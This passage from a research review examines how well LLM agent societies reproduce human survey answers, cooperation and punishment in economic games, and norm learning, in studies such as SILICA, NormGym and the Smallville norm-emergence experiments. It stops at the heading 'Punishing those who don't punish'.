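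In a simulated queue, agents like these would object or stay silent according to one or two lines of their personas. Every agent whose persona included "following rules" might object at once, while all the others stayed silent. A developer might then adjust the number of rule-followers until objections were as common as in real life, but the agents' reasons for objecting would still be wrong.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found the same exaggeration on other surveys. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. This is compatible with the complaint about flattened groups, because members of a simulated group can be too similar to one another while the groups differ too much.

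Chen and colleagues also tested whether two Claude models and two Llama models could predict a person's answer better than a lookup table that gives the usual answer of people with the same demographics. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9 per cent of the time, and the best model matched it. On 16 questions about values in 63 countries, the models scored 14 to 22 percentage points below the table when they had to give a single answer. Larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest one.

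These results conflict less with Park and colleagues' success than they seem to. If demographics such as age and education determine only a small part of what people think, nobody could predict individuals' views well from them, and a model that relies on them will produce stereotypes. Interviews give the model information that demographics don't contain. Using both interviews and survey answers, Park and colleagues reduced most of the distortions they measured by about half, including the lack of variation and the excessive sorting by ideology.

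Results are better for whole groups. Chen and colleagues' models came close to the human distribution of answers on the American questions when asked to state the percentages directly. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a simulation, small enough to run on a laptop, that predicted the distribution of answers to unseen questions from surveys it had trained on. On average, about 4.5 per cent of respondents would have had to change their answers for the prediction to match, compared with 5.1 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics. On entirely new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than this specialised simulation (3.3 against 4.7 per cent).

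Even if simulated respondents matched people's survey answers, they might not behave like people. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for a company that simulates respondents, argue in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that validation should aim at what people do when something is at stake. They cite early evidence that simulated respondents share almost exactly the posts they say they believe, whereas in people belief and sharing are only moderately related. Simulated agents that condemn littering might likewise litter less often than people who condemn it.

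Kutzner and colleagues also want agents to be inconsistent in the ways people are. When researchers ask people how satisfied they are with life in general and with one part of it, the correlation between the answers is about 0.32 or 0.67, depending on which question comes first. Agents whose answers don't depend on question order would look more reliable than people but would simulate them less well.

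### Judging what is appropriate

A person's confidence in banks is an opinion, and a model that mispredicts opinions might still predict norms well. The most encouraging evidence comes from Strimling and colleagues, who found that GPT-4.5 came closer than any participant to Americans' average ratings of 555 combinations of behaviour and place. Its predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in those averages.

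The comparison was uneven, however. The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average and took the mean of five attempts. The participants gave their own view of how appropriate each behaviour was and weren't trying to predict the average.

Suppose that ten neighbours rate playing music in a shared garden on a scale from 0 to 9. Five of them give it a 2 and five give it an 8, so the average is 5. A model that predicts 5 matches the average exactly, while every neighbour's own rating is off by 3, even though none of them holds the model's view. A simulation in which every agent rates the music 5 would therefore miss the quarrel that the real neighbours would have.

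Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are reporting their impression of a shared standard rather than a private taste. This is plausible where people broadly agree, as they do about fighting in church. They also suggest giving people the same prediction task as the model, as Krupka and Weber already do in their experiments. Until someone runs that comparison on these scenes, it is unclear whether GPT-4.5 knows American norms better than Americans do or just had an easier task.

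For some purposes, a developer needs only the average view. An assistant that advises a user on whether to drink water during a job interview should know how most people would see it. But the developer could ask a model to predict that average directly, without simulating a society. A simulated society is useful for teaching a model how people object, argue and give way, and for that the agents have to disagree about as much as people do.

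Simulated respondents sometimes don't disagree at all on moral questions. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer as 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey, simulating each person 30 times. The questions included 19 on whether acts such as divorce or theft can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The average answers were moderately close to the human ones. But across all the questions, including some on immigration, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was only about 24 per cent of that of the human answers.

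For seven acts, the simulated respondents all gave the same answer. For example, they all gave a 1 to claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. Real Singaporeans gave it an average of 2.51 with a standard deviation of 2.20, so quite a few thought it could sometimes be justified. The spread of simulated answers was most realistic for homosexuality, where it reached 70 per cent of the human spread. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model's answers reflect homosexuality's status as Singapore's one active moral controversy. If so, simulated societies may reproduce disagreements that people write about and miss those they write about less.

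A model may be able to describe more disagreement than its agents show. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives a case in which a model correctly describes a 70–30 split when asked for the distribution of answers, but doesn't produce that split when asked repeatedly for single answers. Chen and colleagues similarly found that their models matched human distributions much better when they stated percentages. A harness could ask for the percentages once and then randomly assign views to agents in those proportions. It would have to assign related views together, though, to avoid producing the mismatched respondents in the queue-jumping table.

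### Norms in ninety societies

Strimling and colleagues studied only Americans and warned that models might do worse elsewhere. Three of them tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 15 everyday behaviours in ten situations each. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average rating for every combination of behaviour and situation.

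The differences the models predicted between societies were, on average, only 43 to 49 per cent as large as the real ones. The models were also often wrong about which societies were stricter. For each combination of behaviour and situation, Eriksson and colleagues correlated the predictions with the real ratings across societies, and the average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33. A model can therefore correctly predict that people everywhere prefer laughing at a party to laughing at a funeral, but predict poorly where laughing at a funeral causes the most offence.

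Accuracy varied widely by behaviour, with the models doing best on kissing and flirting and poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity. That would fit the Singaporean results, where the most publicly contested question had the most realistic spread.

Two obvious remedies helped little. The people surveyed were mostly students, but asking GPT-5 to predict students' ratings barely improved the match. Prompting in the survey's own language helped modestly, though part of the gain came only from more varied predictions. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a clear test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model recovered the difference between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

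When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the models' ratings were generally closest to their own predictions for the United States. A simulated society with no stated location is therefore likely to follow roughly the norms the model predicts for the United States. Naming another country in the personas would move the ratings, but on this evidence by less than half the correct amount and often in the wrong direction. In the experiment on punctual and unpunctual dinner guests proposed earlier, the two pupils could therefore turn out alike because the teacher models the two countries' customs poorly, even if simulated societies can in principle teach a local norm.

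### Correcting the simulation with a few human answers

Biased simulated answers can still be useful if someone measures the bias. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small sample of human answers to measure it.

Suppose that simulated respondents judge 10,000 scenes and disapprove of what happens in 80 per cent of them. People then judge 200 of these scenes, picked at random. In the 200, the simulated respondents disapproved of 78 per cent and people disapprove of 62 per cent, so the simulation was 16 points too harsh. Subtracting this error from the result for all the scenes gives the corrected estimate:

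80 − (78 − 62) = 64 per cent

The answer is 64 rather than 62 because the 200 scenes happened to be slightly milder than the rest. The simulated respondents disapproved of 78 per cent of them, compared with 80 per cent overall, and the large simulated sample makes it possible to adjust for this difference.

How much the simulation improves the estimate depends on its mistakes in individual scenes. Suppose that it wrongly condemned 32 of the 200 scenes and made no other errors. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the human sample alone. Suppose instead that it wrongly condemned 48 scenes and wrongly excused 16. The net error is still 32 scenes, or 16 points, so the corrected estimate is still 64 per cent, but its margin of error is almost 8 points. In that case, the developer would have done better to use the 200 human judgements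 alone.

The method also assumes that the people and scenes in the small sample represent the ones the developer cares about. Tigre and Souto point out that a correction can be right for a whole population but wrong for parts of it. They cite Krsteski and colleagues (2025), who found that correcting at population level reduced the bias for non-Hispanic white respondents by 44.7 per cent but increased it for women by 58.5 per cent. If a simulated society is too harsh on men who interrupt and too lenient on women who do, one overall correction could worsen one of these errors.

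A corrected average is enough for a researcher who wants to know how often people disapprove, but it doesn't give a developer better training data, because a model trains on each scene's label. The estimate of 64 per cent is the same whether 32 or 64 of the 200 labels are wrong, and it doesn't show which labels are wrong among the 9,800 scenes that nobody checked. Changing labels at random until the total is right would make the labels worse. In the case with 32 wrong labels, switching 32 of the 156 condemnations to approval at random would fix about seven mistakes and introduce about 25 new ones.

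With numerical ratings, the correction would have no effect in a method like Stable Alignment, because it lowers every rating by the same amount and the training formula depends only on the differences between ratings.

To improve the labels, the developer has to find out which scenes the simulation misjudges. From people's judgements, the developer might learn that most of the scenes it wrongly condemns involve someone speaking sharply to a rule-breaker, and could then correct only those ratings. Two hundred judgements would cover only a few such patterns, because each kind of scene needs enough human ratings. Where the simulation and people disagree most, it may be simplest to have people label the scenes.

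## Experiments with human benchmarks: cooperation, punishment and shared conventions

Economists and psychologists have long used games to study how people treat one another. In these games, each player's choices affect what the others earn. Researchers can have agents play the same games under the same rules and compare every round with what people did.

### Three games and how people play them

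In a public-goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player who contributes c therefore earns:

20 − c + 0.4 × (total in the pot)

A player loses 0.6 tokens for each token they contribute, but the group receives 1.6 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 44.

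People usually start by contributing about half their tokens, then give less and less. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses Swiss data as a benchmark, in which contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. In another version, players can punish one another after each round, paying one token for every three they take from someone. Punishment keeps cooperation going, with people contributing about 15 tokens in the final round, compared with 3 when they can't punish.

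In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject low ones, giving up money to punish an unfair proposer. Across many experiments, proposers offer 40 per cent of the sum on average, and responders reject 16 per cent of offers.

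*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a minimal naming game. A speaker sends a hearer a random word from its list, inventing one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that word, both players delete all their other words. Otherwise, the hearer adds it. Human groups playing such games reach a shared name although nobody sees the whole group. A committed minority that always uses a different name can overturn the convention once it reaches 21 to 25 per cent of the group. The game involves no unfairness to punish, and in Bicchieri's terms the shared name is a convention rather than a social norm, because nobody thinks a player ought to prefer one name to another.

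The first move in a game reveals little about norms. A player who contributes 10 of 20 tokens may expect the others to do the same, or may just find half a natural amount. Later rounds help distinguish the two, because people who follow a norm do so only if others do too. Suppose four players start at 10 tokens and then each give 90 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round. By the tenth round they each give less than 4 tokens, whereas four players who simply like giving half would still give 10.

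### Where the match with people ends

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 9,115 runs of such games. The test suite, SILICA, has five environments: a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the public-goods game, a set of bargaining games, the naming game and the 11–20 game. In the 11–20 game, two players each request between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for, plus 20 more if they asked for exactly one point less than the other.

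Bin Tareaf set margins for most of these comparisons before the first run. For public-goods contributions, a model counted as matching people only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for its difference from the human average lay entirely within plus or minus 10 percentage points. Axtell and colleagues wanted this kind of test for docking.

| Measure | Human benchmark | Models that match |
|---|---|---|
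| Public goods, first round | 50% of tokens | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, last round | 15% of tokens | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum game, average offer | 40% of the sum | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game, average gift | 28% of the sum | 0 of 12 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 20–50% of choices | 0 of 12 |
| Naming game | A convention always forms | 10 of 12, in most runs |

The first-round matches are weaker evidence than they seem. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half its tokens in both the first and last rounds. In pattern-oriented modelling, its first-round contribution would count as a weak pattern, because a rule as simple as "give half" can produce it.

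Seven of the eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and three contributed the same amount. Gemma-2, for example, went from about 10 tokens to nearly 20. Only Qwen3-32B declined, from 3 tokens to none. A human-like decline is possible under the simulation's rules, because contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent in the same environment among simple rule-based agents that each adjusted to what the others gave.

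Teo found much the same in six Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, across 360 combinations of size and other settings. Average contributions rose over the ten rounds at every size. Yet when Teo told the largest model what the others would give and asked for its own contribution, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, depending on the settings. People who cooperate conditionally give 0.5 to 0.7 more. So the model answered a hypothetical question roughly as people do, but its agents did not play the repeated game that way.

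Teo concludes that the agents don't revise their beliefs between rounds. The agents may also have had too little to react to, since all four ran on the same model with the same prompt, whereas a human group often contains someone who gives little and disappoints the rest. Replacing one agent with a scripted player who never contributes would show whether the others then give less.

### When the option to punish lowers contributions

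In SILICA, allowing punishment lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, by as much as 53 per cent of a player's tokens. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

Bin Tareaf concludes that agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. Teo's results suggest that part of the problem is whom the agents punish. Agents running on three of the six Qwen 2.5 models tended to punish players who had contributed more. Some human groups do this too, usually because free-riders take revenge on those who punished them. The agents showed no sign of revenge, and with two of the three models they targeted higher contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

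Bad targeting can't be the whole explanation. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as people in many societies do, yet its final-round contributions still fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.5 tokens. Teo also warns that the direction of targeting changed with model size and wording. The option to punish lowered contributions in all six models, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it raises people's contributions by about 12.

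Training on transcripts of these games could teach a model that criticism makes people cooperate less, or that generous people deserve to be criticized. Ratings of single contributions might not reveal the problem.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

Bin Tareaf also changed the set-up one feature at a time. Changes to what the agents knew or had to do, such as a selfish persona or a shorter memory, produced a significant shift in 56 of 111 comparisons. Such shifts are often reasonable, since a selfish person would play differently too. Changes that only presented the same information in another form produced a significant shift in 8 of 71 comparisons.

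Those eight include some very large effects. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama-3.1. Phi-3 formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when its persona was written as a sentence and in none when it was written as a table. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, which many researchers would regard as harmless, lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points.

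Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should claim no more from a simulation than its robustness audits support. An exploratory probe, which only suggests a hypothesis, needs a modest check that the result doesn't depend on one prompt or model. A claim about why something happens needs broader checks, and a claim about what a policy would do needs the broadest. Ye and colleagues don't discuss training, but training on a simulation seems closest to making a policy claim, because a developer acts on the result and the trained model then affects real people.

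On their audit card, researchers first state the claim, then decide which changes should affect it. More like-minded neighbours should make an echo chamber stronger, so a result that changes with them only limits where the claim holds. Writing a persona in bullets shouldn't affect cooperation, so if it does, the finding depends on how the simulation was built. They answer the objection that full audits cost too much by saying that researchers can test the features most relevant to their claim and report which ones they left out.

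A follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), measured how such sensitivity changes when agents interact. Changing the persona's format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against scripted opponents, but by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also became more sensitive in pairs, while DeepSeek-V3.2 became less so. Developers therefore can't assume that errors in a society will be no larger than those they find by testing agents one at a time.

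The follow-up also shows how hard it is to establish which features are safe to ignore. In the earlier experiments, a longer feed strengthened echo chambers among GPT-5.2 agents, while how often agents became active had no significant effect. In the new experiments, activity frequency had a significant effect and feed length did not.

### Have the agents read the experiment?

When agents behave like people, they may be repeating a published result from their training data. The best-known dispute about this contamination concerns *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). In it, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of agents, typically 24, play a naming game in which two agents at a time each chose a name, such as F or J. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained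 a history of its own past rounds but no mention of a wider group.

The groups of agents settled on shared names, and small committed minorities could overturn them. Groups also favoured particular names, sometimes even when agents tested alone had shown no preference. For example, all 40 runs ended with M when the options were Q and M. Testing agents alone could miss this kind of bias, which appears only when they interact.

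In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections. First, the simulation's code removes an agent's other words after a match, which makes agreement more likely whatever the model does. Second, the models may already know the game. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether they recognised them. Most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it, though fewer predicted that a whole group would converge. If agents act on such knowledge, researchers learn only what was in the models' training data. Disguising the game with strange symbols wouldn't help much, because a model could still recognise its structure.

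In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that deleting words after a match is a standard part of the game and only produces agreement within a pair. Different pairs start with different words, so agents that always repeated their first success would stop the group from converging. When they questioned the models, the answers also described a game against one partner, so the models can't have been reproducing training text about populations.

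The paper's best evidence that interaction affected the outcome comes from the committed minorities. An agent that had merely learned to stick with a successful name would ignore the minority, but the agents changed their choices in response to it. This doesn't show that people would have chosen the same way. The paper also acknowledges that the ultimatum game may be a worse case. When the researchers informally asked models about it, most answered that they had based their choices on the existing literature.

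The same doubt applies to more detailed human-like results. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models rejected more offers in the ultimatum game when the researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people do in some experiments. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from published summaries.

### Shuffling the names and changing the payoffs

In SILICA's version of the naming game, six models formed a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. In the five cases where Bin Tareaf had kept the full record, the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first of the ten listed names. They seemed to be reciting a solution without negotiating.

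But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions, so some negotiation did take place. They still ended up with the same name as before, which means they shared a preference for the name itself and not just its place in the list. The agents in the 2024 study also favoured one name, A, from the start when given the whole alphabet.

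Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs in the ultimatum game so that memory and self-interest would lead to different choices. Players divide 100 points, and by researchers' usual estimate, people tend to reject offers below roughly 30. In the altered game, a responder who rejects gets 40 points instead of nothing.

| Offer | More profitable choice | Choice that a remembered human threshold suggests |
|---|---|---|
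| 20 | Reject and get 40 | Reject |
| 33 | Reject and get 40 | Accept |
| 45 | Accept and get 45 | Accept |

Only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish the two explanations. An agent that accepts 33 loses 7 points by behaving as if it were in the familiar game. In the original design, the same model made and received the offers, and most models never proposed one in this range. Bin Tareaf therefore presented every model with a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50.

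One of the twelve models, R1-Distill, rejected offers up to 37 almost every time and accepted 40 and above. Two models moved their threshold part of the way, and two moved it in the wrong direction. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as would be expected if it were using a remembered human threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including 10 points when it could have had 40. The average rejection rate would hide these differences.

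People often defect in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, when their partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf made a similar change to this game, making cooperation the more profitable choice in every round so that nobody had a reason to defect. Qwen3-32B cooperated in rounds one to nine but still defected in 32 per cent of final rounds.

These tests can detect recitation, but passing them doesn't show that an agent follows a norm. R1-Distill chose the larger payoff, as a selfish player would. A person who resents unequal offers might reject 45 points and take 40. Bin Tareaf has no human data for the altered game, and running it with people would supply a benchmark that isn't yet in the models' training data.

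### Three tiers of claim

SILICA grades findings on a ladder with three tiers:

1. An exploratory finding holds in the standard set-up for at least one model.
2. A robust finding also keeps the same direction in at least 80 per cent of the variations, in at least three model families, and survives the altered payoffs.
3. A transferable finding also matches the human figure within the margin, and the transcripts are consistent with the mechanism that produced it in people.

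No finding reached the third tier. First-round contributions matched people's in most models, but the third tier requires more than a matching number. Convention formation reached only the second tier because the agents agreed between 2 and 28 times faster than the classical naming game, even with shuffled lists. That game is a computer model, so a comparison with the speed of human groups would have been more informative.

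I doubt that convention formation deserves even the second tier. The three model families that earned it that place were Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and the last two come from the same company. Bin Tareaf counts it in the finding's favour that rewarding agents for choosing different names did not reverse it. But agents that responded to their payoffs would stop agreeing once agreement lost them points, so this stability may be a sign of recitation. The results for committed minorities are a further reason for caution, because none of the seven models for which Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point had one in the human range, although two came close, at 20 per cent.

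The plan that Bin Tareaf deposited publicly about three hours before the first run also left out the ladder. It included the margins and main outcomes, so the failure to match last-round contributions is more trustworthy than the grades. One person designed the tests, ran them and analysed the results. All the models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the only reasoning-trained model, R1-Distill, completed only part of the programme. The human figures come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and the punishment figure comes from a single experiment.

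### Larger and newer models

Larger models might do better, but so far they differ from people in other ways. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models' cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time, though that figure comes from one-round games and the models played ten rounds.

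The trends in cooperation over ten rounds differed even more. In the final round, people typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round, then never in the last. A society of Claude agents would therefore overstate how often people cooperate when nothing forces them to, and a society of Gemini agents would understate it.

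Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a betrayal. Norms require this sort of conditional behaviour, although a model could also have learned it from the many published accounts of the strategy "tit for tat". The larger models played only against scripted opponents, with one trial for each combination, and Affonso did not run the planned checks of wording and personas at scale.

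Cooperation can also change sharply from one version of a model to the next. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent over four generations. A developer who validated a simulated society on one model would have to repeat the work after an upgrade.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, with a game about a shared danger. Six players have 40 units each and ten rounds to collect 120 units between them. If they fail, a catastrophe may destroy whatever they have kept. Human groups reach the target mostly when the risk is high. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units, an equal share, at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was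 zero and giving could only lose them money.

Removing moral language from the prompt made little difference. Several models correctly identified the higher-paying choice when asked separately, but they hardly changed what they gave. Telling the agents that only their own cash mattered reduced most of the pointless contributions. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from giving little at low risk to giving an equal share at high risk.

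An agent that contributes regardless of the danger or what its partners do resembles someone following a moral rule more than a social norm. Such agents might make pleasant assistants, but a society of them would give a model trained on it few examples of how people react when others stop cooperating. The experiment also shows why researchers should mix different players. When all six players were copies of one model that gave exactly its share, the group succeeded, but in mixed groups a single player who stopped giving in the last round often made everyone fail.

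*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of earlier experiments, describes evidence from bargaining games that better reasoning moves models towards the choices that are optimal in game theory rather than towards the human average. R1-Distill's success in the altered ultimatum game fits this pattern.

The training that makes models helpful may explain why their first moves match people's better than their later ones do. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further on what people approve of. They tested how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions by people playing repeated games against language models. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, but the further-trained models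 were better at predicting decisions in the first round and in games with only one round.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that this training teaches models the behaviour people endorse. That behaviour predicts opening moves well, but people also bluff, retaliate and hold grudges as a game goes on. A developer might therefore want to use base models to simulate what people do and further-trained models to rate it. But predicting a move is easier than playing a whole game. When Teo had base models play the public-goods game, they contributed less at the start than their further-trained versions, but their contributions still rose over the rounds.

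## Tests of norm learning and enforcement among agents

An agent that waits its turn in a simulated queue may have learned from the other agents that they expect it to, or it may be repeating what its training text said about queues. A developer who only wants a model to know about queues can ignore the difference, because language models already know about them. The difference matters if the simulated society is supposed to teach a model norms it doesn't know, such as the unwritten rules of a particular office or town, because agents that only repeat their training text can't supply those.

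### Rules that nobody could know in advance

Researchers can rule out that an agent is repeating a norm from its training data by testing it with a rule that makes no sense. No model's training data includes the rule that customers of a certain café may move only on even-numbered turns, so an agent that follows this rule must have learned it in the simulation. Li and colleagues built their test, NormGym, from such rules, which they call "silly rules", a term from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019).

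People have many silly rules, such as what to wear on one's head or which words are rude, and punish violations as seriously as if they did real harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that such rules are useful because they let members of a group see often, and without losing much, whether the others enforce rules at all. Köster and colleagues (2022) found a related benefit among simulated foragers that learned by trial and error, without language models. A taboo on a poisonous berry helped the foragers avoid it. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped them further, because it gave them more practice in punishing.

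### A newcomer among scripted customers

In NormGym, a language model controls a newcomer to a café, bank or similar place, drawn as a grid. The newcomer has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Simple programs control the other five to nine agents. During the learning phase, at least one of them ignores a hidden rule, so the newcomer can see violations as well as compliance. Anyone who breaks the rule wears a red cross for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points per errand and loses 20 per violation.

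| Family of rules | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs two steps to the right, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule, and after each step it writes down its best guess. Li and colleagues then freeze the guess and send the newcomer on fresh errands, three times in the same café and three times in a different building. In every test, the shortest route breaks the rule, and the newcomer succeeds only if it finishes both errands without a violation. It must finish the errands because an agent could otherwise pass by standing still. Li and colleagues also trained simple programs from scratch on the same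 task. One kind completed all its errands when violations carried no penalty. With penalties, its completion score fell to 11 per cent, and it spent more than half its steps waiting.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 per cent of the tests in the familiar café, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 per cent. None of the four small open models got above 4 per cent. Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3 per cent of tests in a new building, so what it had learned wasn't tied to one floor plan. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded 90.7 per cent of the time, which suggests that it can follow these rules and that most of its failures came from not working them out.

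Li and colleagues based the human figure of 88 per cent on the best result for each rule. Fifty people tried two rules each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each rule. The figure shows that the tests are solvable, but an average person might do no better than Claude Opus 5.

### Learning only from one's own penalties

The guesses improved most after the newcomer itself broke the rule, less after it saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred at step 40 that agents must keep their distance from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. It then observed other agents make 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule without penalty, but dropped the idea only at step 96, when it was penalised itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own mistakes.

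The harness may be responsible for some of this. Its memory records the newcomer's own penalties, including up to five older ones, but not other agents' penalties. Another agent's red cross appears only in the picture for that step. This could well explain why the models learned less from other agents' violations. It is a weaker explanation for the 173 moves, because the picture at each step showed that the agents had no crosses, and the memory kept the model's recent reasoning. Rerunning the test with every agent's penalties in the memory would show how much of the gap remains.

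The models also inferred rules that didn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, classed 43 per cent of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses as spurious. In one case Claude correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several no-go areas. A NormGym newcomer can only move or wait, so an invented rule can at worst make it take a detour. In a society where agents also punish, one agent could punish another for breaking an invented rule, and a third might take the punishment as evidence that the rule is real.

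Li and colleagues tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, training it on 33 of the rules and testing it on the other 17. The model did best when it was trained both to choose permitted moves and to judge other agents' moves. Its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53 to 84 per cent, and its success rate in the full test rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent (seven of 51 runs). But its guesses still barely changed after it saw what happened to other agents. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

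These results are discouraging for a simulated society whose agents are meant to learn norms from one another. When someone at a real bus stop tells off a queue-jumper, everyone within earshot learns from it. If agents learn only from their own penalties, each one has to be told off before it learns the rule, and until then it does whatever its model predicts people do at bus stops. For a familiar norm, the result could look very human, and a reader could not tell from the transcripts that the agents had taught one another nothing.

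However, red crosses are a poor substitute for speech. People who object to a queue-jumper usually tell him what he did wrong, and GPT-5.6 Sol did well once it had the rule in words. Norms may therefore spread much better in a society that talks than NormGym's results suggest.

### Norms that came with the instructions

In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) placed ten agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the simulated town of Smallville. In each of five runs, the agents spent two game days around a café. Some liked smoking in public, speaking loudly or tipping, while others had the opposite preferences. By the end of every run, all ten had accepted and were following "no smoking indoors" and "be quiet in public", and conflicts had almost vanished.

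The agent Carlos Gomez, a seasoned smoker, lit a cigarette in the café at nine in the morning. Tamara Taylor told him that smoking was harmful, and he apologised and put it out. Twelve minutes later he was smoking again, and Abigail Chen told him that the café strictly prohibited it. The next day he complied, and when another agent lit up, he reminded them of the rule.

Ren and colleagues put the norms in the instructions from the start. They made three agents, including Abigail, "norm entrepreneurs" whose descriptions favoured both rules. The harness had these three turn their views into explicit rules and speak to anyone who broke one. It then prompted each listener to extract a rule from the conversation, and to keep its stored rules in mind when planning the day. Before storing a new rule, the harness checked for conflicts with rules the agent already held. But the seven ordinary agents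 started with no rules, and Carlos's taste for smoking didn't count as one, so it couldn't block the new rule at this step.

The study shows that a rule can spread through conversation to agents whose descriptions incline them against it, and that those agents will pass it on, but it doesn't show that a society can come up with a norm. The best candidate for an invented norm is "maintain a healthy environment", which nobody had planted, but it adds little to complaints about smoke.

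Tipping also became the norm every time, although the agents began evenly split. Ren and colleagues credit the two entrepreneurs who supported it. But the models may have favored tipping already, since Eriksson and colleagues found that models' unprompted ratings resemble the models' predictions for the United States, where tipping is usual. Having the entrepreneurs promote an arbitrary rule, such as leaving only through the left door, would separate persuasion from prior agreement, because GPT-4 is unlikely to favor such a rule already.

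### Punishing those who don't punish

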